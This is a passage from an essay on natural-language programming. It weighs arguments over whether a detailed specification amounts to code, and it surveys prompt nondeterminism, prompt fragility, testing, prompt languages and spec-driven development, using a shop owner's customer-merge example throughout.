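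The biggest change since the 1964 letter is that a language model isn't the obedient servant Dijkstra described. It infers what the user meant. As Dijkstra recognized, this is convenient, but it also means the model sometimes does something the user never intended.

He also expected that machines people could program in their native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. People have now built such machines and are getting considerable value from them, as Marc Brooker points out in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (December 2025). Brooker is an engineer who works on AI agents at Amazon, so he has a stake in this conclusion, but the machines clearly exist.

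### Gonzalez's argument that a detailed specification is code

Dijkstra guessed that if English had been the only way to instruct computers from the start, computer scientists would have spent their time working their way back to a formal system. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez thinks that people who write specifications for coding agents are now doing just that. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (March 2026), she argues that anyone who makes a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably must turn it into code or something very like it. The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

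1. A program settles what happens for every input.
2. A specification that reliably produces the right program must settle just as much.
3. So it must contain the same decisions.
4. So it is no simpler than the program.

Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project that manages coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for it and invites people to have an agent build their own version in any programming language. Gonzalez shows that much of this document reads like code. One part lists the fields of a database record with the type of each. Another gives a formula for how long the software should wait before it retries a failed job:

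delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum).

The delay is in milliseconds, so the software waits 10 seconds after the first failure, 20 after the second and 40 after the third, up to a default maximum of five minutes. One section of the document repeats earlier settings to help the coding agent, and another is a program in an invented notation.

She then gave the specification to Claude Code and asked for a version in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had to get Claude to fix. Even after the error messages stopped, the software made no progress on a test job that only required creating an empty repository. She compares this with YAML, a widely used format for settings files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and an official set of tests, yet most programs that read it don't fully conform to the specification.

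These examples support her case less than they seem to. One failed build doesn't show whether the specification was incomplete or the agent failed to follow it. The YAML case has the same problem, and nobody would need to write a YAML reader if a detailed specification were code. Her measurements also count against the fourth step, since she puts the Symphony specification at a sixth the size of OpenAI's version of the program. A forum commenter on her article counted 3,388 lines of documents and 16,063 lines of code in the project, a ratio of about one to five. Gonzalez would say that the document is short because it is still incomplete, and her failed build is consistent with that.

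Gonzalez's second complaint, which applies to specifications of any length, is about the claim by some advocates that writing a specification first makes people think harder. She replies that this can't be expected when companies adopt specifications to save time. If the user hasn't thought clearly about the task, an agent can't supply the missing clarity. She considers parts of Symphony's document a heap of "specification-shaped" sentences without a purpose.

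### Decisions that nobody needs to make

The second step of the argument assumes that every decision in a program matters. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal specification, rejects this in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a reply to the comic strip that also inspired Gonzalez's article. A request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres leaves open whether the tool should be a website or a phone app, and whether it should treat a mile as 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. If the person asking would be happy with any reasonable version, the request is detailed enough.

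In Wayne's terms, a specification *S* stands for the set *P*(*S*) of all programs that satisfy it, and code picks out one program from the set. If *A* is the set of programs that the user would accept, the specification is sufficient when

*P*(*S*) ⊆ *A*.

This is close to what it means for a prompt to be complete. Gonzalez's conclusion follows only if *A* contains a single program. Suppose a program involves 200 independent yes-or-no choices and the user cares about 15 of them. The specification has to settle only those 15, which leaves 2¹⁸⁵ acceptable programs.

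Wayne adds that the programmer must act in good faith, since a converter that also mines cryptocurrency would satisfy the request too. A harder problem is that the user may not know which 15 choices matter. The shop owner would probably have assumed that how to handle blank email addresses was one of the 185 that don't.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who designed the formal specification language TLA+, gives an example of how much shorter a specification can be than code. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (2015), he describes a program that lines up formulas on a page the way their author intended. Nobody can specify exactly what an author intended, so he wrote six rules in careful prose. The program came to 850 lines, and when the results looked wrong, he found the rules much easier to understand and correct than the code. Lamport guesses from long experience that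 a couple of prose sentences would be enough to specify 95% of the code programmers write, excluding systems in which many computers work together. For those he recommends formal methods, and Brooker quotes his remark that "Prose is not the way to precisely describe algorithms."

### Short phrases that stand for many decisions

The fourth step fails if a short text can stand for many decisions. Brooker observes that once people have agreed on what "average" or "authenticated" means, they can use the word in every later request without redefining it. Similarly, someone who asks for a change to an existing system doesn't describe the whole system again.

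Programming languages do this too. A programmer who calls a sorting function relies on decisions that someone else made. But a function's name leads to one definition that anyone can look up, while the meaning of an English phrase depends on the reader. If the owner asks for the "average" order, one reader may calculate the mean and another the median. A short phrase is therefore safe only if the reader shares the writer's definition, as with the names in the tangram game.

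### Programs that begin as conversations

Brooker mainly objects that critics treat English as something a computer has to turn into a perfect program in one attempt. He argues that almost all programs have always started as requests in natural language, usually vague ones. Programmers fill some gaps with common sense and ask about others, such as whether the software must keep its data when a machine fails. A language model lets the computer take part in this conversation, so Brooker regards each round as part of the method, though critics see it as a failure.

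This loop is a good description of how people make software, and it explains why a vague request can lead to a good program, but it doesn't show that the request was a program. When a manager used to ask a programmer for a monthly sales report, nobody called the manager's memo a program, because the programmer still had to make most of the decisions. Those decisions still have to be made in the loop, which spreads them over several rounds and leaves many to the model.

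Brooker accepts that a loop isn't enough when the answer must be exact, or when nobody can see that the current answer is wrong and another round is needed. In those cases he would go back to a programming language or a formal specification. Alternatively, software could translate the English rules into logic, look for contradictions, and show its restatement to the person who wrote them. Some of his colleagues have built such a system for written policies. It depends on the person noticing any mistake in the restatement. In his letter, Dijkstra considered this unlikely because readers try to understand what a text is meant to convey and so overlook the nonsense in it.

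### Useful imprecision

Syme (2025), in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, questions whether imprecision is a fault. He compares prompting with constraint programming, in which a person states conditions and the software looks for any solution that meets them. For example, a manager can ask for a rota in which nobody works two nights in a row and leave open who works on Tuesday. Syme thinks much of what critics call ambiguity is useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less. In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), he goes further and suggests that clear writing could replace symbols in programming, since it is now good enough to guide computers repeatedly.

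The comparison supports Wayne's point about sets of acceptable programs, but it also shows that English prompts lack a guarantee. Any rota that a constraint solver returns meets every condition the manager stated. A language model may break one, and a long list of conditions makes this more likely. A general instruction is also harmless only when the user would accept every result it allows, which was true of the cat's name but not of "remove the duplicates".

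### Assumptions behind ordinary code

Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that ordinary programming is less exact than its defenders suggest. Most programs use libraries of other people's code, which programmers rarely read. They rely instead on a short description and many unwritten assumptions, which an update can break within days. Livshits sees the same problem in reverse with AI, where the machine guesses what the human wants, rather than the human guessing how a library behaves.

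A programmer can test one version of a library and keep using it, whereas a model's guesses may change from run to run. Livshits still identifies a weak point in the first step of Gonzalez's argument, because a program determines what happens for every input only together with its libraries, and the programmer may not know what those libraries do.

### Replacing English altogether

*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* takes the opposite view from Syme. It accepts that models and other tools will make code so cheap that companies can discard and regenerate it whenever their requirements change. But it argues that this will work for large systems only if people write the requirements in an unambiguous specification language instead of natural language.

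The model for this is SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A query describes the answer the user wants, and the database software decides how to find it. The query can leave open details that don't matter, such as the order of the rows. Unless it asks for a particular order, the software may return them in whatever order is quickest. Programmers save the query and let the software work out a new plan each time. The proposal would treat whole programs the same way, and a computer would check a mathematical proof that each new version meets the specification.

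This position agrees with Wayne that a specification can be much simpler than a program, and with Dijkstra that it should be formal. But it sets a stricter standard than Wayne's standard of good faith. A company should imagine that its biggest competitor may write any program that meets the specification, and should keep adding to the specification until it would accept any such program. Language models could still help draft the specification if people review the formal version.

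Someone then has to write or at least check that version. Wayne doubts that people who don't program can do this, and cites Cucumber, a tool meant to let business staff write formal specifications, as a failed attempt. Livshits adds that a full formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

Formal specifications can also have gaps. Livshits describes a test that runs a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checks that each number in the result is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. The writer must also specify that the result contains the same numbers as the original list, and may forget to, just as the owner forgot the blank email addresses. Under the SQL proposal, a wrong specification of one internal part will usually make the proof about the whole system fail, which exposes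 the error. But no proof can check whether the specification of the whole system matches what the owner wants.

### One rule in English, Python and SQL

A rule from the spreadsheet example shows what each kind of text leaves open: "rows match if their emails match after trimming and lower-casing; keep the most recently updated". Trimming means removing spaces at either end. The rule is simpler than the one in the owner's full prompt, which also compares names. In Python, it might look like this:

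```python
latest = {}
for row in rows:
    email = row["Email"].strip().lower()
    if email not in latest or row["Updated"] > latest[email]["Updated"]:
        latest[email] = row
```

The program goes through the rows one at a time. For each email address, it remembers the row with the latest date so far. An SQL query can instead describe the result, which consists of every row that has no newer row with the same address:

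```sql
SELECT * FROM customers AS a
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM customers AS b
  WHERE lower(trim(b.email)) = lower(trim(a.email))
    AND b.updated > a.updated
);
```

Suppose Python receives a blank email cell as empty text and a missing date as its special value for "nothing", while the database marks both as missing.

| Case | English rule | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rows share the latest date | Assumes that one is the latest | Keeps the row that comes first | Keeps both |
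| Several rows have no email address | Doesn't say whether blanks match | Merges them all into one row | Keeps them all |
| One of two matching rows has no date | Doesn't say | Stops with an error | Keeps both |
| The Reeds share an address but have different dates | Keeps one of them | Keeps one of them | Keeps one of them |
| Order of the rows in the result | Doesn't say | Order in which each address first appears | Any order |

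Both pieces of code are reasonable translations of the sentence, but they handle ties, blanks and missing dates differently. A model that has only the sentence could produce either. This is a small example of Dijkstra's third premise, because "the most recently updated" sounds exact and makes it easy to overlook a possible tie.

The code does settle these cases, but perhaps nobody chose the outcomes. Python keeps the first of two tied rows only because the program uses ">" rather than "≥". SQL keeps all the rows without an email address because it never counts two missing values as equal. If the database had stored the blanks as empty text, the same query would have kept only the newest of those rows.

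The code doesn't settle everything either. If Python reads the dates as text, it compares them character by character and treats 09/05/2026 as later than 04/12/2026. The till file puts the day first, so this places 9 May after 4 December. The program looks the same whether Python reads the dates as text or as dates, so a reader has to know how the data arrived. Livshits describes this kind of unwritten assumption. All three versions also lose one of the Reeds, because the rule is wrong.

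The comparison partly supports Gonzalez's claim. To get the result she wants, the owner has to add that blanks match nothing and that rows with tied or missing dates should all stay. This takes about as many words in English as symbols in Python, and she would have to make these decisions in any language. But she never has to think about the order of the rows, which the Python program determines anyway. Wayne is right on that point, and a longer program would contain many more such choices.

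She can read the two additions to the English version and recognise what she wants. She can't do that with the SQL query, although it happens to treat blanks and ties as she would wish. But she can test the SQL query and the Python program without reading either, using four rows: two John Smiths with no email address, and two rows for Anna Lee with the same date but different phone numbers. The Python program leaves two rows and the SQL query leaves four, so she can tell that the SQL query is the one that follows her rules.

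## How far prompts and written specifications behave like programs

Once the shop owner has a SQL query that follows her rules, she can save it and run it every month. She can also save her long prompt and have a model merge the files each time. Both texts control a computer, but she can't rely on them in the same ways. The table lists what programmers usually expect of code and how far each use of a prompt provides it.

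| What programmers rely on | Prompt that a model carries out | Specification that a model turns into code |
|---|---|---|
| The text has a fixed meaning | No, it depends on the model | No, but the resulting code has one |
| The same input gives the same result | Only with special server software and an unchanged model | Yes, until someone regenerates the code |
| A change affects only what it should | No | Only if the tool leaves the rest of the code alone |
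| The computer reports errors | At most, errors of format | Errors in the code, but not missing requirements |
| Parts combine predictably | Partly, if software checks what passes between them | Yes, within the code |
| Tests show whether it works | Yes, but as a success rate | Yes, as with other code |
| Old versions can be restored | The text can, but the model may have changed | Yes, if the team saves both texts |

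### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained the main reason in September 2025.

Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1, but adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ first and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum to 10²⁰. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

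A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the software chooses the fastest order of additions for a batch of that size, so the shop owner's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same results. A common explanation blamed graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations a model needs to generate text normally avoid this problem.

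To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same.

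This makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the lab's improved version. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. On a shared server, one user's need for repeatable answers can also slow everyone else. When *LLM-42* (2026) ran 11 requests together and only one needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why companies use the method mostly for debugging.

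More selective methods may reduce this overhead. LLM-42 generates text in the usual way, then, only for requests that need repeatability, checks it and redoes it where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of the calculation the same whatever other requests the server is handling. In a test with three models, 32 prompts gave identical results alone and in a batch of 32, though the answers were no longer than eight tokens. The test used a temperature of 0.6 and a fixed seed, the starting number for the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the draws repeatable but doesn't remove rounding differences, so a developer has to control both the seed and the rounding differences.

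*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences hardly changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model's output is therefore most likely to vary where more than one token is plausible. The shop owner may get the same row for Anna Lee every month, while the two John Smiths are handled differently from one month to the next. A clear rule about blank email addresses should make the result more repeatable as well as more likely to be right.

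Most users can't do much about the remaining causes of variation in a model's answers. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude models since Opus 4.7 reject any request that changes the temperature from its default. Providers may also replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, and this can change the answers even if everything else stays the same.

Perfect repeatability still wouldn't make the prompt equivalent to the query. A program that shuffles a playlist gives a different order each time, but its programmer can guarantee that every song appears exactly once. A perfectly repeatable model could merge the Reeds into one customer every month. The owner also needs the model to apply the same rules to new rows as her files change, and identical answers on last month's files don't show that it will.

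### Small changes to the text

The owner can change how her Python program reads dates without worrying that it will stop ignoring capital letters in email addresses. In a prompt, changing one instruction can affect how the model handles the others, because each token of the answer can depend on the whole text. The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed reported that prompts were fragile and that minute details mattered. Yang and colleagues likewise found that editing one part of a prompt can change whether a model meets a requirement the prompt doesn't state.

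In *IMPROMPT*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) show how much the form of a prompt can matter. They gave small models the same tasks in ordinary English and as a structured prompt with a labelled tag for each step. On 13 tests that asked for a word's part of speech, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 92% with the English prompt and 46% with the tagged one. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini scored higher with the tags, 54% compared with 38%, but this is a difference of only two tests.

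Both models are old and small. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, seemed less sensitive to layout in Eliav's comparison of formats, but this doesn't show that they are insensitive to changes in wording. An unedited prompt can also have a different effect on a new model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 interprets prompts more literally than Opus 4.6, so a developer may have to spell out what the older model inferred.

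Changing one prompt can also affect others that depend on it. Suppose a customer service system uses one prompt to label each message "refund" or "delivery" and a second prompt to answer it. If an edit makes the first prompt return "money back" instead of "refund", the second may answer a refund request as an ordinary question. Liang and colleagues found this tight coupling between interdependent prompts. Ordinary software can check the label against a list before passing it on, but it can't determine whether the label fits the message.

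### Why a missing requirement causes no error

The software that receives requests for Claude produces error messages. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the message for a request that tries to turn off the model's reasoning. The message names the unsupported setting and suggests what to use instead. The software can detect this error because it has a list of permitted settings. It has no list of what a travel prompt should contain, so a prompt that never mentions visas produces no error as long as it is good English that the model can answer.

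Ordinary code has the same weakness, since a compiler can't detect that the Reeds are two people. But code often fails visibly when it reaches a case nobody planned for. The short Python program for merging rows stopped with an error when one of two matching rows had no date. A model given the same rows would probably pick one and continue, so the owner wouldn't learn that her rule had a gap. Her full prompt partly addresses this by instructing the model to copy unsettled cases to the Check sheet, but that works only if the model identifies them as unsettled.

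Finding the cause of a bad result is also harder with a prompt than with a program. A Python programmer can pause a program after any line and inspect the values. Sentences in a prompt don't run one after another, so the developer has to delete or rewrite a suspect sentence and try again. The developer may need several runs to distinguish the effect of the edit from chance, and the edit may change how the model follows the remaining sentences.

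### How developers work with prompts

The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed couldn't tell what a prompt would do just by reading it, so they formed an idea of how the model behaved by trying things. Even people who had written dozens of prompts and revised each one many times couldn't reliably predict the results. The developers worked quickly and unsystematically, and their requirements changed as they discovered what the model could do.

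In a follow-up, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what developers need to know when they change a prompt. They interviewed 16 developers, watched eight at work and surveyed 50, and compiled a list of 50 information needs. They then compared the list with the features of 72 tools. Sixteen of the needs, including four of the most important, were not addressed by any tool. Even where a tool could help, most developers found the information by hand.

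The two studies aren't independent, because the second reuses unreported material from the first. Neither measures how often prompts fail, and developers may find current models easier to predict than those of 2024. Still, the second study argues that the main needs will remain as models improve, because someone has to decide what the software should do and whether its output is good enough. The number of people affected is growing. The study cites a 2025 GitHub report that counted 700,000 new projects using language models through a programming interface, 178% more than the year before.

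### Version control and tests

Many methods for managing changes to code also work for prompts. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) argued that writing prompts for software should become its own engineering discipline. Skill with wording may be enough in a chat, but nobody reads every answer from a prompt inside a customer service system. Dingler wants each such prompt to have an owner, a saved history, a written contract for its inputs and outputs, automated tests, and a way to restore the previous version.

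Saving versions of a prompt is easy because it is text. Dingler uses Grok, xAI's chatbot, to show what can happen when prompt changes aren't controlled. In May 2025, one unreviewed change to its system prompt put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring reviews of changes. But saving the old text isn't enough to restore the old behaviour. The record must also include the examples, settings and exact model, and even then the provider may have withdrawn or changed that model.

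Tests carry over too, but one pass means less. Dingler suggests contracts such as "at least 95% of outputs fit the required format". If a prompt's true success rate were exactly 95%, it would still pass 58 tests in a row about 5% of the time:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051.

A developer who wants to rule out a success rate of 95% or lower with 95% confidence needs 59 runs without a failure. But a good prompt with a 98% success rate would pass this test only about 30% of the time, so a practical test needs more runs and has to allow a few failures. These figures assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the software will receive.

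Dingler thinks cost explains why many teams don't test prompts properly. Ordinary tests are practically free to run, whereas each prompt test costs money. Suppose a team has 200 test cases, runs each five times, and needs four model calls per run. Testing each change then takes 4,000 calls. With 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per call, this would cost $56 at Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 5.5, or half that if the team can wait for batch processing. A company can afford this for an important change, but probably not for every minor edit. The bill would be much larger for an agent that works for hours on each case.

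Dingler calls the resulting backlog "prompt debt". It includes prompts that have no tests, and phrases that nobody dares to delete because nobody remembers why they are there. In one study Dingler cites, researchers searched more than 93,000 files of code that uses language models for problems the programmers had acknowledged. Among the problems specific to language models, those involving prompts were the largest category. The count leaves out problems that nobody noticed. Dingler's case for the proposed discipline relies on incidents and argument, without comparing teams that follow it with teams that don't.

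### Languages for writing prompts

Another approach is to change how people write prompts. LMQL, an early example, combines prompt text with SQL-like commands and lets the programmer restrict the model's output. DSPy goes further in separating the task from its wording. The programmer declares what a step receives and returns, such as "question, context -> answer", and the system can search for the wording that scores best on a set of examples. Programmers then rarely need to read or edit the wording, much like the machine code a compiler produces.

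Wu and colleagues object that a DSPy programmer still has to choose how the model should carry out each step, for example whether it should reason before answering. Their language, Imprompt, leaves such choices to a compiler. A program that compares two of the shop owner's rows could look like this:

```
let same = reason "Are {row1} and {row2} the same customer?" as Bool
if same { say "merge" } else { say "keep both" }
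```

The word `reason` puts a question to the model, and `as Bool` requires the answer to be true or false. If the programmer forgets `as Bool`, the type checker reports an error before the program runs, because a branch condition can't be arbitrary text. A programmer who left the same requirement out of an ordinary prompt would get no such warning.

Imprompt has two compilers. The first turns the whole program into one prompt, with tags around the condition and the branches, and works out which outputs the program permits, here "merge" and "keep both". While the model writes, the software blocks every token that couldn't lead to a permitted output. The second compiler sends only the question and restricts the answer to true or false, and ordinary software then selects the branch. With the first compiler, a model could decide that the rows belong to different people and still write "merge",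 a mistake that is impossible with the second.

Neither compiler can ensure that the model answers the question correctly. If the model outputs "true" for the Reeds, the program merges them without an error. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the type checker accepts the question "What day of the week is it today?" with a required answer of true or false. Types can enforce the form of an answer, but they can't express a requirement such as "write in the style of Shakespeare".

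The experiments used three small models. On 276 questions about US tax law, the step-by-step compiler scored between 51% and 59%, compared with 49% to 56% for ordinary prompts. The final answers were yes or no, so random guessing would score 50%, and the improvement is weak evidence of whether anyone could use the system for tax advice.

The results on 67 tests of shorter tasks, such as labelling and reformatting text, were more striking but less consistent. Phi 3.5 Mini improved from 39% with ordinary prompts to 79% with the step-by-step compiler, while Gemma 2 9B fell from 75% to 70%. On one formatting task, Phi rose from 28% to 94% and Gemma fell from 78% to 28%. Imprompt therefore gives a prompt a formal grammar but not a fixed meaning. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that each compiler defines its own version of what a program means.

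Commercial services already offer part of what types provide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can return data guaranteed to fit a given structure. Dingler warns that enforcing the format while the model generates text can make its reasoning worse. BAML, another language for prompts, instead leaves the output unconstrained and repairs its format afterwards, but the repair may change the meaning of the output.

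### Sharing variables with a prompt

Moving data between prompts and ordinary code is also difficult. A prompt normally runs separately from the surrounding program, so the programmer has to turn the data into text, explain the format to the model, and convert the reply back. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents Nightjar, a system that removes most of this work by letting a prompt read and change the variables of a Python program.

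In their example, a program stores which papers cite which, and a user types "Update the graph so paper 5 cites 14." The hand-written version sends the whole collection to the model and has it return a complete updated copy. With Nightjar, the model reads the user's request, looks up paper 14, and adds paper 5 to its list. Python carries out each step, and the next line of the program can use the changed list. If the user types "Exit, please.", the prompt can also end the loop that reads new requests.

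On six requests to a small collection of papers, the average pass rate was 83% with Nightjar and 33% with the hand-written version, but Nightjar took 77 seconds instead of 31. Across all the researchers' tests, Nightjar was at least as accurate as the hand-written programs, with gains of 4% to 19%, and needed 39.6% fewer lines of code on average. Its running time ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 times that of the hand-written version.

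Part of Nightjar's advantage in the example comes from the choice of comparison, in which the model has to copy a whole collection to add one citation. This makes mistakes more likely. A programmer could instead have written a function that changes a single entry, though with Nightjar the programmer doesn't have to think of that function.

It also makes the effects of a prompt harder to contain. When a programmer passes a copy of some data to a prompt and checks what comes back, the model can't change anything else in the program. In Nightjar, the model can change an object that other parts of the program use, so a misunderstanding can cause a failure in code far from the prompt. For the shop owner's merge, it would be safer to give the model copies of the rows and let ordinary code update the customer list.

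### From specification to code

When a model turns a text into code, the code restores many of the missing guarantees. The remaining problem is how the text and the code stay in agreement. In spec-driven development, a team writes a specification before the code and uses it to direct the model. Two of the tools that Böckeler reviewed, Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, divide the work into similar stages:

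1. The developer describes a feature, and the model expands the description into requirements.
2. The model proposes a technical design that meets them.
3. It divides the design into small tasks.
4. An agent writes the code for each task.

The developer can correct each document before the next stage. She can catch a wrong assumption while it is still one sentence, but she also has more text to read. A mistake she misses in the requirements can pass through the design and the tasks into the code, and all four will then be consistent with each other.

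GitHub Next's *SpecLang*, a research prototype for making phone apps, goes further and treats the specification as the main source. A developer types one line, such as a request for an app that lists popular posts from a news site. The model expands it into a short specification and builds the app, which runs next to the text. When she changes a sentence, for instance to move the authors' names to the right, the software rebuilds the affected part. She adds detail only where she doesn't like what she sees.

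One of GitHub Next's sample specifications shows how a gap can remain in careful prose. It describes a web page that tracks a task's progress, shows any errors in a red box, and goes to a page called "success" when progress reaches 100%. If a task reached 100% with errors, a page that followed these rules literally would show the errors and immediately go to the success page. A check for contradictions may miss this, because the two rules don't contradict each other. A model writing the code might follow the rules literally or guess that a failed task shouldn't count as a success. Testing the code with a failed task would show how it handles the case.

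### When the specification and the code disagree

When a program doesn't match its specification, a team that treats the code as the source fixes the code, and the specification soon becomes outdated. The team can instead treat the specification as the source, correct it, and have the model write the code again. The Shape of Code's *Specification based programming* (June 2026) recommends this approach for software that has to last. The post proposes a cycle in which the developer and the model first write some code together. The model then uses the transcript to update the specification, leaving out ideas they abandoned. Finally, the model generates the whole program again from the new specification, and the developer tests it.

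Under this approach, people writing the specification have to work around the model's mistakes, just as programmers work around faults in a compiler. The specification could fill up with sentences that describe an old model's weaknesses rather than the product. A newer model may not need those sentences, and people may not remember which ones are safe to remove.

Regenerating everything can also change things that nobody meant to change. Take the earlier example of a program with 185 choices that its specification leaves open, and suppose that each has a 1% chance of changing when the model writes the code again. The chance that all of them stay the same is

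0.99¹⁸⁵ ≈ 0.16,

so about five rebuilds in six would change at least one. The owner may not mind which order the columns come in, but the label printer may stop working if the order changes. A choice that didn't matter when she wrote the specification can matter once something else depends on it. SpecLang limits the problem by rebuilding only the part that her edit affects. GitHub Next also hopes to show developers the decisions the model has made, so that they can copy the important ones into the specification.

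As a further check, the post suggests generating several programs from the same specification and comparing their results. When the programs disagree, either one has a bug or the specification leaves something open. The Python and SQL versions of the owner's rule exposed gaps in the English sentence this way. But they agreed about the Reeds, because the rule itself was wrong, and comparing more versions wouldn't have revealed that.

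Readers of the post disagreed about how much of the code a specification can replace. One argued for keeping the generated code, because a model is much less likely than a compiler to produce an equivalent program the next time. The post's author also thinks it is useful to publish at least one generated version as a reference. Another reader said his team generates its specifications once, adjusts them by hand, and then rarely changes them. His team uses the specification mainly to start the work, and the code soon becomes the source.

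These are opinions from practice, and neither the post nor its comments measure time, defects or rework. The failures that Böckeler and Gonzalez reported are also single cases. They show that a specification doesn't yet work like source code for a compiler, but not whether writing one first saves time on average.

A disagreement between the two texts also doesn't show which one is right. One of the readers repeatedly starts a new conversation, gives the model both texts, and asks it to find and fix one discrepancy, until it starts reporting discrepancies that aren't real. A person still has to say which text to change. If the owner's query keeps all the customers without an email address and her English rule doesn't mention them, a model that treats the rule as correct might "correct" the query and delete them. She can prevent this by saving her four test rows with the query and having the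 model edit the existing query when a rule changes. If the new version leaves fewer than four rows, it has broken a rule she wanted to keep.
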